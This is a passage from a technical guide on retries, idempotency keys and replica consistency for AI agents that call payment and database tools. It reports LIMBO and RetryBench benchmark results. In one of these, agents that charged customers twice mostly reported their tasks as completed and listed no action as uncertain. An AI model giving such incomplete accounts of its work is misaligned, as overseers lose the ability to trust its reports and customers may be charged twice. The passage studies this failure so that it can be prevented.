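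The weaker contract makes the proof harder. After an error, the prover has to consider both outcomes, so errors on ten different invoices produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. A proof that handles each invoice separately avoids listing them all, but the scaffold still has to call `list_charges` before it can act on any of those invoices. Some useful statements also can't be proved from an error alone, such as telling a customer "the payment failed and we took no money." The agent also needs `list_charges` to return an empty list, which is evidence only if the list shows every earlier charge (the *visibility* assumption).

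This contract still assumes that success responses are accurate, so it doesn't repair the second rule. To repair it, the developer can change the scaffold to accept only a non-empty list as evidence of payment. The contract for `charge` can then allow either outcome after any response, and both rules still hold. The proofs now need the *answers* assumption only for `list_charges`, which is much safer to test because it changes nothing. This approach adds a call for each invoice, and a delay whenever a new charge is slow to appear in the list. If the service also lists declined charges, the scaffold has to check the status of each entry, or a declined card will again count as a payment.

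## Repeating a call after a timeout

Even the weaker contract for `charge`, in which an error means "unknown", assumes that the outcome is settled by the time the scaffold stops waiting, which may be false. Suppose the scaffold sends `charge(7)`, waits 30 seconds and hears nothing. Any of these could have happened:

- The network lost the request, so the service never saw it.
- The service charged the invoice, and the network lost the reply.
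- The request is waiting in a queue, and the service will carry it out a minute from now.

After a timeout, the scaffold can't tell whether the request was lost, the service has already made the charge, or the service is about to make it, because it receives nothing in all three cases. An extra confirmation message wouldn't help, since the network can lose that too. If the request was lost, the scaffold has to send it again or the invoice stays unpaid. Otherwise, sending it again charges the customer twice, unless the *repetition* assumption holds and a second copy of the request has no further effect.

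A late commit is a request that takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting. Duplicates can also arise without a timeout, when a network or message queue delivers one request twice. In that case, the scaffold receives an ordinary success response.

### Methods that are meant to be repeatable

Every HTTP request names a method, such as GET to read something, PUT to replace it or POST to submit something new. The HTTP standard classifies GET, HEAD, OPTIONS, PUT and DELETE as idempotent, but not POST or PATCH, according to *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft addition to the standard (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026).

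This classification covers only the intended effect of a request. According to the standard, the exact effects of a PUT request cannot be determined from outside the server. A PUT that replaces the current version of an article may also add an entry to the article's version history, so repeating it could add a second entry. Some servers ignore the rule altogether. In a 2017 draft about retries, Nottingham, an editor of the HTTP standard, reported that many GET requests have side effects.

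Even a truly idempotent call can do harm when repeated. Let $f(s)$ be the state of the world after making a call in state $s$. The call is idempotent if

$$f(f(s)) = f(s).$$

This covers two copies that arrive one after the other. If another call $g$ comes between them, the *repetition* assumption needs

$$f(g(f(s))) = g(f(s)),$$

which doesn't follow. Suppose an agent sets a customer's address to Oak Street, gets no answer and sends the request again. The second copy succeeds. The customer then moves and changes the address to Elm Street, after which the delayed first copy arrives and changes it back. The Chapar bug, in which a repeated update overwrote a newer one, had the same form.

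Under the current standard, as ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?* summarises it, a client should not automatically repeat a non-idempotent request unless it knows that doing so is safe or can detect that the original never took effect. Resty, a library for sending HTTP requests, broke this rule by retrying every method by default. In a bug report on GitHub, the user F7502 described how it had repeated a POST request and caused problems in their system. A scaffold built on such a library can send a charge twice even though its own code contains no retry.

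### Idempotency keys

Payment services take charges by POST, so they need a way to recognise a repeated request. They usually use an idempotency key, a label that the caller creates and sends with the request. When the service receives a new key, it carries out the request and stores the result under that key. If it receives the same key again, it returns the stored result without carrying out the request again.

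Stripe recommends long random keys, so that two requests don't share one by accident. It also compares the parameters of a repeated request with those of the original and returns an error if they differ, as Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains. Before a change described in Stripe's *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015), a reused key caused an error only if the caller sent it to a different operation. An agent can trigger the newer error because a language model that writes a request a second time may reword the description of the charge. Stripe then refuses the retry, which is safe but leaves the outcome of the original request unknown. A scaffold avoids this by saving the original request and resending it unchanged.

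Services differ in how they handle a repeat of a failed request. Stripe stores the first result, success or failure, so a repeat after an HTTP 500 error returns the same 500. Lead Bank's *Idempotent Requests* warns that, depending on the error, the bank's API may attempt the operation again. If the first attempt moved the money despite the error, the second could move it again.

Keys also expire, after which the service treats a repeated key as new. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours and Lead Bank for 48, but Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes. A provider's test environment may use a different window from the real service. In Checkout.com's *Idempotency* (2024), keys lasted 24 hours in production but 120 seconds in the sandbox, though the sandbox window has since become 24 hours too.

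The draft by Jena and colleagues would standardise the header that carries the key. Jena and Dalal (2021) posted the working group's first version in July 2021. The seventh revision, by Jena and Dalal (2025), was due to expire in April 2026, and version 08 followed on 22 October 2026. The draft is still a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Stripe and Adyen already use the proposed header name, `Idempotency-Key`, while PayPal and Square use names of their own.

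The draft recommends three error codes for misused keys:

| Situation | Code |
|---|---|
| The operation requires a key and the request has none | 400 |
| The caller reuses a key with different content | 422 |
| A retry arrives while the service is still working on the original | 409 |

A 409 response means that the original request is still running. A scaffold that handles it as an ordinary failure and retries with a new key will create the duplicate that the original key was meant to prevent.

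The draft requires services to publish their rules, including any expiry, but only recommends that they enforce idempotency, so adopting it would not by itself make retries safe. A client that knows nothing else about a server cannot assume that the server will use the key. The working group is still discussing how a server should answer a retry once the original request has finished.

### Why checking first is not enough

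Without a key, a carefully designed scaffold would call `list_charges(7)` after the timeout and repeat the charge only if the list came back empty. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no such policy can guarantee exactly one charge if requests can be delayed without limit, for the reason shown in the timeline.

| Time | If the network lost the request | If the request is delayed |
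|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The scaffold sends `charge(7)` | The same |
| 0:30 | The scaffold stops waiting | The same |
| 0:31 | `list_charges(7)` returns an empty list | The same |
| 0:32 | The scaffold sends `charge(7)` again | The same |
| 0:33 | The service makes the charge, so $n(7) = 1$ | The same |
| 1:30 | Nothing happens | The service carries out the original request, so $n(7) = 2$ |

The empty list was accurate in both columns, but sending the charge again was right in only one. Waiting two minutes before checking would have prevented the duplicate charge in this run, but not in a run where the request took an hour.

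For the general proof, take any policy that bases the agent's actions on what the agent observes. The agent may read, wait or choose at random. Suppose that whenever the request was lost, following the policy gets the invoice paid within time $T$ after the timeout.

1. If the request was lost, only a new request can create the charge. The policy must therefore send one within time $T$.
2. Now suppose the original request is delayed instead, and takes effect at time $\delta$ after the timeout, where $\delta > T$. Before then, invoice 7 has no charge, just as if the request had been lost, so every read gives the same answer.
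3. Since the policy has seen the same things, it makes the same choices and sends a new request within time $T$.
4. The service carries out the new request and later the original, so $n(7) = 2$.

This is Li's Proposition 1, except that Li asks for a slightly longer delay, adding the time that reads may lag behind writes. The argument holds without this extra time.

The proposition assumes that the call isn't idempotent and accepts no key, and that the caller can neither see nor cancel a pending request. It also assumes that there is no limit on how late a request can take effect, and that the policy always finishes the job when the request was lost. The problem can be avoided if any of these assumptions is relaxed. If the provider promises that no request takes effect more than $\Delta$ seconds after the timeout, the scaffold can wait that long, plus any lag in the list, and then check the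 list. According to Li, few APIs document such a limit. Alternatively, the scaffold can refuse to resend a charge after a timeout. This avoids double charges but leaves some invoices unpaid until a person looks into them.

### Why one key is enough

Resending a request is safe if it carries an idempotency key, whatever happened to the original. Li's Proposition 2 assumes that the service carries out requests with the same key at most once and returns the original outcome for repeats. The scaffold puts a key on its first request and resends it with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement.

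1. Every copy carries the same key, whether it is the original, a retry or a duplicate made by the network. At most one of them adds a charge.
2. The scaffold stops only when the service acknowledges the request, so at least one copy has added a charge.

In the timeline, the service would recognise the key at 1:30 and return the result of the earlier charge, so there would be exactly one charge. If a call that does several things, such as making a batch of charges, is interrupted, the service must also resume it where it stopped.

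The proof depends on three assumptions. The first request must include the key, because the service can't match a retry to an original that had no key. The service must check and record the key in one indivisible step, or two copies that arrive together may both pass the check. It must also keep the key for as long as any copy might still arrive.

Real services forget keys, so a limit on delay is still necessary. It only has to be shorter than the key's lifetime, which is a much easier condition for a service that keeps keys for a day than for one that keeps them for half an hour. In one of Li's experiments, requests are delayed by between 40 seconds and 2 hours, with the logarithm of the delay spread evenly over that range. The share of delays longer than 30 minutes is

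$$\frac{\ln(7200/1800)}{\ln(7200/40)} \approx 27\%,$$

so Chargebee's window would be too short for about a quarter of them. These delays are invented, and most real ones are probably much shorter.

The second step of the proof can also fail. If the original request ended in a 500 error and the service returns that stored error to every retry, the scaffold never receives an acknowledgement. The customer still pays at most once, but the scaffold has to find out another way whether the charge exists. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises callers who lose the connection to retry with the same key and parameters for 24 hours, then stop and reconcile the outcome.

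A contract for the payment tool can include these limits:

```
charge(i, k)
  requires  i is an existing invoice
            every request with key k has the same parameters
  ensures   all requests with key k that arrive within 24 hours
              of the first add at most one charge to i, in total
            n(j) stays as it was for every other invoice j
```

### LIMBO: what agents do after a timeout

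Li built LIMBO to measure how agents cope. It simulates six services: billing, email, social media, support tickets, a database and software deployment. The agents do ordinary office tasks, such as billing two or three customers and then notifying the finance department. Each task ends with an instruction to perform every action exactly once.

During each simulated task, one chosen call goes wrong in one of twelve ways. Some are plain errors, such as a rate limit or a renamed field. Others hide the outcome, such as a timeout that looks the same to the agent whether the service did nothing, acted but its reply was lost, or will act 90 seconds after the request. The simulator records everything the services do, and a second charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

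Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, some of them inside the production scaffolds GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate in a minimal scaffold.

| Model | A read would reveal the outcome | Request still in flight | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
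| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The column for revealed outcomes combines lost replies, calls that succeeded but returned a 500 error, and batches that stopped halfway. GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned episodes, so Li leaves it out of the pooled figures.

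When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. They first checked whether the action had gone through, saw that it had, and continued without resending it. After a misleading 500 error, they duplicated the action in 8% of episodes, perhaps because an explicit error looks more like a failure than silence does.

When the request was still in flight, the same models created duplicates in 56% of episodes. Their habit of checking first led to the timeline above. All 123 agents that waited a minute or more before resending also created a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited for the documented lag of the list they were checking, but that lag is how long a finished action takes to appear in the list, not how long a request can take to start.

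Double delivery produced a duplicate in 74% of episodes for these models. The rate hardly varied between them because the agent sees only a success and has nothing to react to. In most of the remaining episodes, the call was idempotent or carried an idempotency key.

A model can guard against a late commit by asking someone what happened instead of sending the request again. Agents that never sent it again created duplicates in 1% of 84 episodes. LIMBO provides a human operator who looks up the outcome of any failed call and replies after 15 simulated minutes, by which time a request delayed by 90 seconds has already run. For actions that agents had no way to check, the strongest models called the operator in 87% of episodes and duplicated the action in 13%, compared with 28% for actions with an up-to-date list to check. Having the list was worse than having no way to check, because it couldn't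 show pending requests and the agents trusted it.

### Waiting, retrying and adding keys

Li also tested changes to the scaffold, including one that made the agent wait before checking and resending. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds and a two-minute wait, 99% of episodes finished with every action done exactly once. When delays varied between 40 seconds and 2 hours, the success rate was 67% with a five-minute wait and 84% with a one-hour wait. The one-hour wait made the average episode last about 50 minutes.

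Automatic retries reduced exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. Following a common default, Li had the scaffold resend calls after timeouts and server errors without telling the model. The scaffold made the duplicate before the model could check anything.

A more careful scaffold, which checked before each retry and added keys where the service accepted them, gave mixed results. The share of episodes without duplicates or omissions rose from 59% to 76% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, one of the weaker models, but late-commit duplicates rose from 50% to 71% for GPT-6 Sol. The scaffold had told GPT-6 Sol that it would check before any retry, and the model then asked the operator less often (3% of episodes, down from 12%), although the scaffold's check was no better than the model's own at detecting requests still in flight.

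Changing the tools worked much better. In the original setup, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent action accepted a key. When Li allowed keys on all of them, with no other change, the overall duplicate rate for four models fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late commits and from 74% to 7% for double delivery. The agents attached a key in 98% of episodes, although doing so was optional.

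The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Agents retried a late-commit request with its original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these ended in a duplicate. In two cases, the agent retried with a new key it had made up, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times it duplicated the action. A scaffold that attaches the keys itself and doesn't let the model change them would prevent both mistakes.

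The scaffold made little difference. The three production scaffolds had duplicate rates of 27 to 30%, compared with 26% for the minimal one. In Li's statistical analysis, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation when a read could reveal the outcome. When it couldn't, the tool's contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%.

The agents' reports usually gave little sign that anything was wrong. In 90% of the 1,279 main-experiment episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. This isn't always the model's fault, since a request delivered twice looks like any other success. But after a timeout, the agent could have reported that one of its calls had received no response.

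Each percentage is the chance of a duplicate after a particular fault, which LIMBO causes on purpose, so it is not an estimate of how often agents charge people twice. If one call in 10,000 ran into a late commit, a duplicate rate of 56% would mean about one duplicate in 18,000 calls. The study did not measure how common late commits are with real services. The wording of the tasks also lowered the rates. When Li removed the sentence about doing everything exactly once, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a read could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late commits.

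### When a retry is justified

Counting duplicates can make a reckless retry look like a good decision. If the network really did lose the request, an agent that resends without a key or a proper check will finish with exactly one charge. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, therefore judge the decision by what the agent could know. Let $o$ be what the agent has observed, $c$ the tool's contract, and $W(o,c)$ the set of all situations consistent with both. A retry $a$ is justified if

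$$\text{Protected}(a,c) \;\vee\; \forall w \in W(o,c):\; \text{Terminal}(w) \wedge \text{EffectFree}(w).$$

A retry is safe if it reuses an idempotency key that the service guarantees will prevent a second effect, and if it repeats the same operation with the same content before the key expires. Otherwise, it is safe only if the agent knows that the original request has ended for good and changed nothing. An empty result from `list_charges` doesn't establish that, because the request may still be in progress.

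Under this rule, the invoice scaffold may retry with the original key, but it may not retry based on an empty list alone. By Proposition 1, a scaffold without keys that follows the rule can't always finish.

Liu and colleagues used the rule to test how well models choose between keys. The prompt states that a call has timed out and that a lookup found nothing but may be out of date. It also gives the original key and explains exactly how keys work. Some versions include a second key, which offers no protection. The model then makes a single decision, such as retrying with a key, waiting or leaving the matter unresolved. The correct choice is to retry with the original key.

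GPT-5.6 Luna's choices depended on how the prompt described the useless key:

| Description of the extra key | Retried with the valid key | Unjustified retry | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key shown | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

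In all 11 unjustified retries, Luna used the extra key. New wordings gave similar results. Luna used the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions with three other phrases containing "recovery key", and in 113 of 120 with three neutral phrases. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose correctly every time in the original test.

The experiment covers only four software tasks, with the models' reasoning switched off, and Luna might do better with it on. But extra keys could easily reach a real agent through a log or an earlier tool result, and a service can't detect that a new key belongs to an old request. When the key was described as unrelated, Luna made no unjustified retries but gave up on 18 of 40 tasks that it could have finished safely, a failure that counting duplicates would miss.

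### A key that changes with the clock

If the model shouldn't choose the key, the scaffold has to produce one. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute it from the request:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent ID},\ \text{action type},\ \text{payload},\ \text{timestamp bucket}).$$

The payload is the content of the request. A timestamp bucket is the period in which the request falls, such as the hour from 10:00 to 11:00. The formula lets the scaffold recompute a key instead of storing it. The bucket lets an agent repeat an action on purpose later. Without the bucket, a monthly reminder with the same text would have the same key every month.

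Problems arise when a retry falls in a later bucket than the original request. Suppose buckets last an hour and the scaffold sends `charge(7)` at 10:59:40. It gets no answer, so it computes the key again and resends at 11:00:10. The new request has a different key because it falls in the next bucket. If the service carries out both requests, the customer pays twice, even though the service has honoured every key it received.

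If the first request is equally likely to fall anywhere in a bucket of length $B$, a retry after a time $d$ crosses a boundary with probability

$$P(\text{new key}) = \min\left(\frac{d}{B},\, 1\right).$$

If a request's key depends on the time bucket it falls in, a retry one minute later has a 20% chance of getting a new key with five-minute buckets and about a 1.7% chance with hourly ones. The service then treats the retry as a new order. Longer buckets make the opposite mistake more likely. If a customer orders two identical gift cards in the same hourly bucket, the second order has the same key as the first, and the service ignores it. No bucket length avoids both problems, because the time of a request doesn't show whether it is a retry or a new order.

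The procedure Mansoor and colleagues describe receives one key at the start and uses it for all of its own retries, so it mostly avoids recomputing the key. The danger arises when something outside the procedure recomputes it, for example when the scaffold restarts after a crash or the model requests the same action in a later step. The key would change if the message were reworded, because that changes the payload, or if a different agent took over the job.

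One study combined idempotency keys with a check before each retry and tested the method on two simulated tasks with Gemini Flash-Lite. At the highest fault level, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% of runs when the agent activated a customer's account, and from 76% to 20% when it recorded an invoice. The comparison favours the method, because the baseline agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs. Stable keys should have prevented the remaining duplicates if the service enforced them, so either the simulated tools didn't enforce the keys or some of the repeated calls carried different ones.

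In a separate test by the team, duplicates occurred in about 42% of baseline runs, 28% of runs where the agent checked and retried, and 20% of runs where it checked but never retried. Li tested a similar check-before-retry wrapper in LIMBO and found that it made almost no difference to the strongest models, which already check for themselves.

### One saved key per invoice

A scaffold can avoid the clock by choosing a random key when it first decides to charge an invoice and saving the key before it sends anything. If it crashes, it finds the key again when it restarts. For a service that keeps keys for 24 hours, the relevant part of the invoice scaffold becomes:

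```
when the model asks to charge i:
    if i is not an existing invoice, refuse
    if i has no saved key:
        call list_charges(i)
        unless the answer is an empty list, refuse
        save a random key, the full request and the time
    while the key is less than 23 hours old and no answer has come:
        send the saved request with the saved key
    if there is still no answer, ask a person to reconcile
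```

The spare hour allows for slow deliveries and differences between clocks. If the bank definitely declines the card, the scaffold may delete the key so that the customer can try another card under a new key. It must not delete the key after a timeout or a 500 error, because the old request may have charged the card or may still do so.

All requests to charge invoice 7 now carry the same key until a definite refusal, so they add at most one charge, provided that every copy arrives within the key's 24-hour lifetime. The scaffold calls `list_charges` before creating a key, but the proof against double charges no longer depends on that list being up to date, as long as the invoice starts with no charges and nobody else can add one. The scaffold does need an accurate list if the saved key is lost or a person has to reconcile a charge after the key has expired.

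## Reads that miss earlier writes

If a scaffold saves one key per invoice and a key is lost or expires, the scaffold still needs an accurate list of charges. Getting one depends on the *visibility* assumption, which is that a read shows every earlier write. A service can break this assumption while working as designed, because large services keep several copies of their data that don't all update at once.

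### Copies that lag behind

Large services keep copies of their data, called replicas, on several machines, often in different parts of the world, so that a single disk failure doesn't destroy everything. A write reaches some replicas before others. If a read goes to a replica that the write hasn't reached, it returns the old value, and nothing in the response shows that the value is old.

Under strong consistency, once the service has acknowledged a write, every later read returns that write or a newer one, as if there were only one copy of the data. Under eventual consistency, the service guarantees only that reads will eventually return the latest write if no new ones arrive. This guarantee has no deadline, so the next read may miss the write.

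Providers offer the weaker promise because the stronger one is slow. Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database, can copy data between regions, which are groups of data centres in different places. According to Microsoft, 99% of strongly consistent writes across regions finish within the time of two round trips between the two farthest regions, plus 10 milliseconds. At every weaker consistency level, 99% of writes finish in less than 10 milliseconds.

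Whether a read can miss an acknowledged write is a matter of counting. Suppose there are $N$ replicas, a write waits until $W$ of them have stored it, and a read asks $R$ of them and takes the newest answer. If

$$R + W > N,$$

the read must ask at least one replica that has the write. Cosmos DB keeps four replicas in a region, and a write waits for three of them. Reads at its two strongest levels ask two replicas, and $2 + 3 > 4$. Reads at the other levels ask only one, which may be the replica without the write. If the service picks a replica at random before the fourth has caught up, the read misses the write one time in four.

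### Two charges for invoice 7

Suppose the payment service has three replicas, A, B and C. It acknowledges a charge once two of them have stored it, but reads from only one. The agent runs in the original scaffold from the invoice example, which has no idempotency keys.

| Time | Event | Charges for invoice 7 on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | `list_charges(7)` returns an empty list | 0, 0, 0 |
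| 0:01 | The scaffold sends `charge(7)` and gets a success answer | 1, 1, 0 |
| 0:02 | The model asks to charge invoice 7 again, and the scaffold calls `list_charges(7)` | 1, 1, 0 |
| 0:02 | Replica C answers with an empty list | 1, 1, 0 |
| 0:03 | The scaffold sends `charge(7)` again | 2, 2, 0 |
| 0:05 | Replica C catches up | 2, 2, 2 |

When a commit is late, the empty list is accurate because the charge hasn't happened yet. Here the charge was completed a second before the check, so the empty list was wrong. A good model wouldn't make the request twice, but the proof has to hold for every model.

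The scaffold could prevent this particular run by keeping its own record of successful charges and refusing to repeat one. That doesn't help after a timeout, when it has no success to record and the list is its only evidence. If the provider promises a maximum lag of $L$ seconds, the prover can write a weaker contract:

```
list_charges(i)
  requires  i is an existing invoice
  ensures   the answer lists every charge for i that is more than
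              L seconds old, and perhaps newer ones, or is an error
            no charge appears or disappears
```

The scaffold then waits $L$ seconds, plus any time it allows for late commits, before relying on an empty list. Plain eventual consistency provides no $L$, so the scaffold cannot rely on an empty list however long it waits.

Mansoor and colleagues allow for slow reads by giving their check three possible results. If the check finds the effect, the wrapper stops. If it finds that the effect is absent, the wrapper resends the request. If the result is "unknown", the wrapper waits and checks again. But an empty list from a lagging replica looks the same as one from an up-to-date replica, so the check needs other information, such as the time since the request, to decide when to return "unknown". Without an $L$, it would have to return "unknown" for every empty list, and the wrapper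 would never resend the request.

### Session tokens

Cosmos DB offers five levels of consistency, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What a client sees |
|---|---|
| Strong | Always the latest acknowledged write |
| Bounded staleness | Old values, but only up to a set number of writes or seconds behind |
| Session | Its own writes, and those of clients that share its session token |
| Consistent prefix | Nearly the same as eventual |
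| Eventual | Old values, which should in time stop appearing |

After each write, Cosmos DB sends the client a new session token, which marks a position in the sequence of writes. The client includes this token in later reads, and if a replica hasn't reached that position, the client tries another. The client therefore always sees its own writes, although other clients may not see them.

A client without a token gets only eventual consistency. According to Microsoft, a client that has restarted also gets only eventual consistency until it writes again. If a tool opens a new database connection for each call from an agent, the agent might add a record with one call and fail to find it with the next, even though the database is set to session consistency.

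Microsoft also writes that even with an outdated token "you always get the most recent data". That seems too strong, because the next sentence describes the token as a minimum, so a replica that has reached the token's position but lacks a newer write can still answer. A prover should assume only that the data is at least as recent as the token.

### A specification of what clients can see

Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe wrote a formal specification of these levels in *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+* (2022), which they presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023. TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps allowed between them. A program called a model checker tries every sequence of steps up to some limit and reports any that violate a given property.

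They left out how Cosmos DB works inside and described only what its clients can observe. The result is 390 lines long, including comments and blank lines, and took two person-months. They wrote drafts from the public documentation and showed them to Rowe, an engineer who works on Cosmos DB, until no more corrections came back. The whole database comes down to four variables:

- `log` is the sequence of all writes stored on any replica.
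- `readIndex` is a position in the log. Every replica has all the writes up to it.
- `commitIndex` is another position. A majority of replicas worldwide have all the writes up to it, so these writes are durable.
- `epoch` counts fail-overs, the events in which other machines take over from failed ones.

At all times,

$$\texttt{readIndex} \le \texttt{commitIndex} \le \text{length of } \texttt{log}.$$

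At any moment, either index can move forward as replicas copy data, or a fail-over can cut off the log at any point after `commitIndex` and add one to `epoch`. A write adds an entry to the log in one step and reports success or failure in a second. At the strong level, it can report success only once `commitIndex` reaches the entry.

At every consistency level, a read may return the latest value at or before some position $p$ in the log. At every level except strong, it may also return any later value. The levels differ mainly in the choice of $p$.

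Suppose the status of an invoice has changed from "draft" to "sent" to "paid", so the log has three entries. Every replica has the first entry and a majority has the second, so `readIndex` is 1 and `commitIndex` is 2. The rule allows these answers:

| Level of the read | Position $p$ | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | `commitIndex` = 2 | sent |
| Bounded staleness | `commitIndex` = 2 | sent, paid |
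| Session, with a token from the third write | 3 | paid |
| Session, with no token | `readIndex` = 1 | draft, sent, paid |
| Consistent prefix or eventual | `readIndex` = 1 | draft, sent, paid |

Hackett and colleagues checked 24 properties on every log of up to six writes, and on random runs of up to 100 steps. They acknowledge that only a human reviewer could find a mistake in the specification, because nothing connects it to Cosmos DB's code. Some cloud providers do check running code against a specification. Murat Demirbas, who worked on an earlier specification of Cosmos DB in 2018, reviewed the new one in a blog post with the same title as the paper. Demirbas doubted at first that a single log could represent a database with a log in each region, but could not find any client-visible behaviour that the specification missed.

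### B, then A

Microsoft's documentation used to say that reads at the consistent prefix level never show writes out of order. According to the documentation, if a client wrote A, B and C in that order, a reader could never see A then C, or B then A then C. Hackett and colleagues found that both sequences are possible.

Even in a perfect database, a reader can see A and then C without ever seeing B. This happens when it reads after the first write and not again until after the third, when C has already replaced B.

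The second requires replicas that hold different data. Suppose five replicas, so a write succeeds once three have stored it. A client writes A and then B under the same key. Replicas 1, 2 and 3 store A, and replicas 1, 4 and 5 store B.

| Replica | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first write | A | A | A | – | – |
| After the second write | B | A | A | B | B |

Each read goes to one replica, which returns its own latest copy. The first read goes to replica 5 and returns B, and the second goes to replica 2 and returns A. If the service chose replicas at random and did no further copying, two reads in a row would return B and then A with probability $\frac{3}{5} \times \frac{2}{5} = 24\%$. In practice, copying continues, so the probability falls quickly.

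If A means "unpaid" and B means "paid", an agent that checks twice could read "paid" the first time and "unpaid" the second. It might conclude that the bank had reversed the payment, and then charge the customer again. A prover who had copied the old promise into a contract could have proved that this never happens, even though it can.

Microsoft rewrote the passage after Hackett and colleagues reported the problem. As of May 2026, Microsoft documents that writes to a single document under consistent prefix "see eventual consistency". The ordering guarantee now covers only transactions, groups of writes that take effect together. If two transactions each update two documents, a read of both documents returns two old versions or two new ones, never a mixture. Microsoft also refers readers to public TLA+ specifications for the precise definitions of all five levels.

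### Bounded staleness and regions

The second issue concerned 13 statements in Microsoft's documentation about the consistency a client could expect depending on which region it read from. In 12 of them, Microsoft promised either consistent prefix or eventual consistency, which Hackett and colleagues had found to be equivalent for single reads and writes.

The thirteenth promised that bounded staleness is as good as strong consistency for clients that read in the region where the writes go. Hackett and colleagues agreed that this usually holds because, by the counting argument above, reads and writes in one region overlap. But if that region fails and another takes over, the new region may not have received the latest writes. Clients can then read old values, and some writes may be permanently lost. Under strong consistency, a write must reach a majority worldwide before it succeeds, so successful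 writes survive a change of region.

Microsoft confirmed these arguments for single reads and writes but kept the statements, because transactions behave differently under consistent prefix and eventual consistency. Hackett and colleagues accepted this. Their specification doesn't include transactions, which they suggest adding in future work, so the equivalence they found doesn't cover an agent that updates an invoice and its ledger entry in one transaction.

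Microsoft now publishes a table showing how much recent data can be lost when a region fails. With one write region and at least one other region, a failure loses no data under strong consistency but can lose as much as the configured limits allow under bounded staleness. Customers with several regions can't set those limits below 300 seconds or 100,000 writes.

The bound can also disappear. Cosmos DB enforces it by refusing new writes when too many earlier ones are still replicating, but only if the database is set to bounded staleness for writes. If writes are strongly consistent and a client asks for a bounded-staleness read, there is no limit on how many unfinished writes that read might show.

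### Failed writes that appear later

A client can also read a write that Cosmos DB reported as failed. In the specification, reporting a failure doesn't remove the entry from the log. The entry may still replicate and become durable, because Cosmos DB completes a write when the outcome is uncertain, even if it can't notify the client. Hackett and colleagues call this behaviour well known but say developers may find it counterintuitive. It is another reason for the invoice scaffold to treat an error from `charge` as "unknown".

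A read can also return a write that is later lost. Replicas serve a write as soon as they receive it, so reads at every consistency level except strong can return a write that isn't yet durable. If a failover then truncates the log, the write disappears.

This affects the second rule of the invoice example, which is that any payment reported as made must exist. A list that leaves out recent charges does not break this rule, but a list that includes a charge the service later loses can lead the scaffold to report a payment that turns out not to exist. If the payment service keeps its charges in such a database, the scaffold needs a strongly consistent read before it reports a payment, although it could use a weaker read to refuse a second charge.

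### A 28-day outage

A service inside Azure used Cosmos DB to pass work between two servers. A dispatcher wrote the details of each task to the database, then put the task's ID on a queue. A worker took the ID from the queue and looked up the details. For one type of request, the worker often found no details in the database.

The outage lasted 28 days and affected thousands of subscriptions. The faulty requests were too small a share of the total to show up in overall error rates, and a customer discovered the problem after 26 days. According to the incident report, the cause was timing. Engineers had changed the routing so that the dispatcher wrote in one region and the worker read in another, which altered the delays. They undid the change and began a multi-year redesign of the whole service.

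Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe (2023), in *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+*, describe how they added the dispatcher, the worker and the queue to their specification, which took about one person-day. They asked the model checker whether the worker always gets the details. It found this counterexample:

1. The dispatcher starts its write. The log has one entry, and both indexes are 0.
2. A majority of replicas store the entry, so `commitIndex` moves to 1. Other replicas don't have it yet, so `readIndex` stays at 0.
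3. Cosmos DB reports success, and the dispatcher puts the ID on the queue.
4. The worker takes the ID and reads without a session token. Its position $p$ is `readIndex`, which is 0, so "not found" is an allowed answer.

The database was set to session consistency, but the two servers never shared a token, so they had only eventual consistency between them. The fault had been there from the start, but the old routing had hidden it because the data nearly always arrived before the worker looked. Testing would have had trouble finding it for the same reason. When Hackett and colleagues used the model checker to test whether the worker always fails, they again found that it does not.

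They fix this by putting the dispatcher's token in the queue along with the ID. The worker then reads at position 1, and the model checker finds no counterexample. The person responsible for the incident report agreed with the explanation.

Cosmos DB met its consistency guarantee throughout the outage, but the engineers had relied on a stronger guarantee that nobody had made. Agents can easily repeat this mistake because they often get an ID from one tool and pass it to another. If `create_invoice` and `charge` run on different servers with no shared token, `charge` may return an error that the invoice doesn't exist, and the model may create it again.

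### A weak promise that AWS keeps

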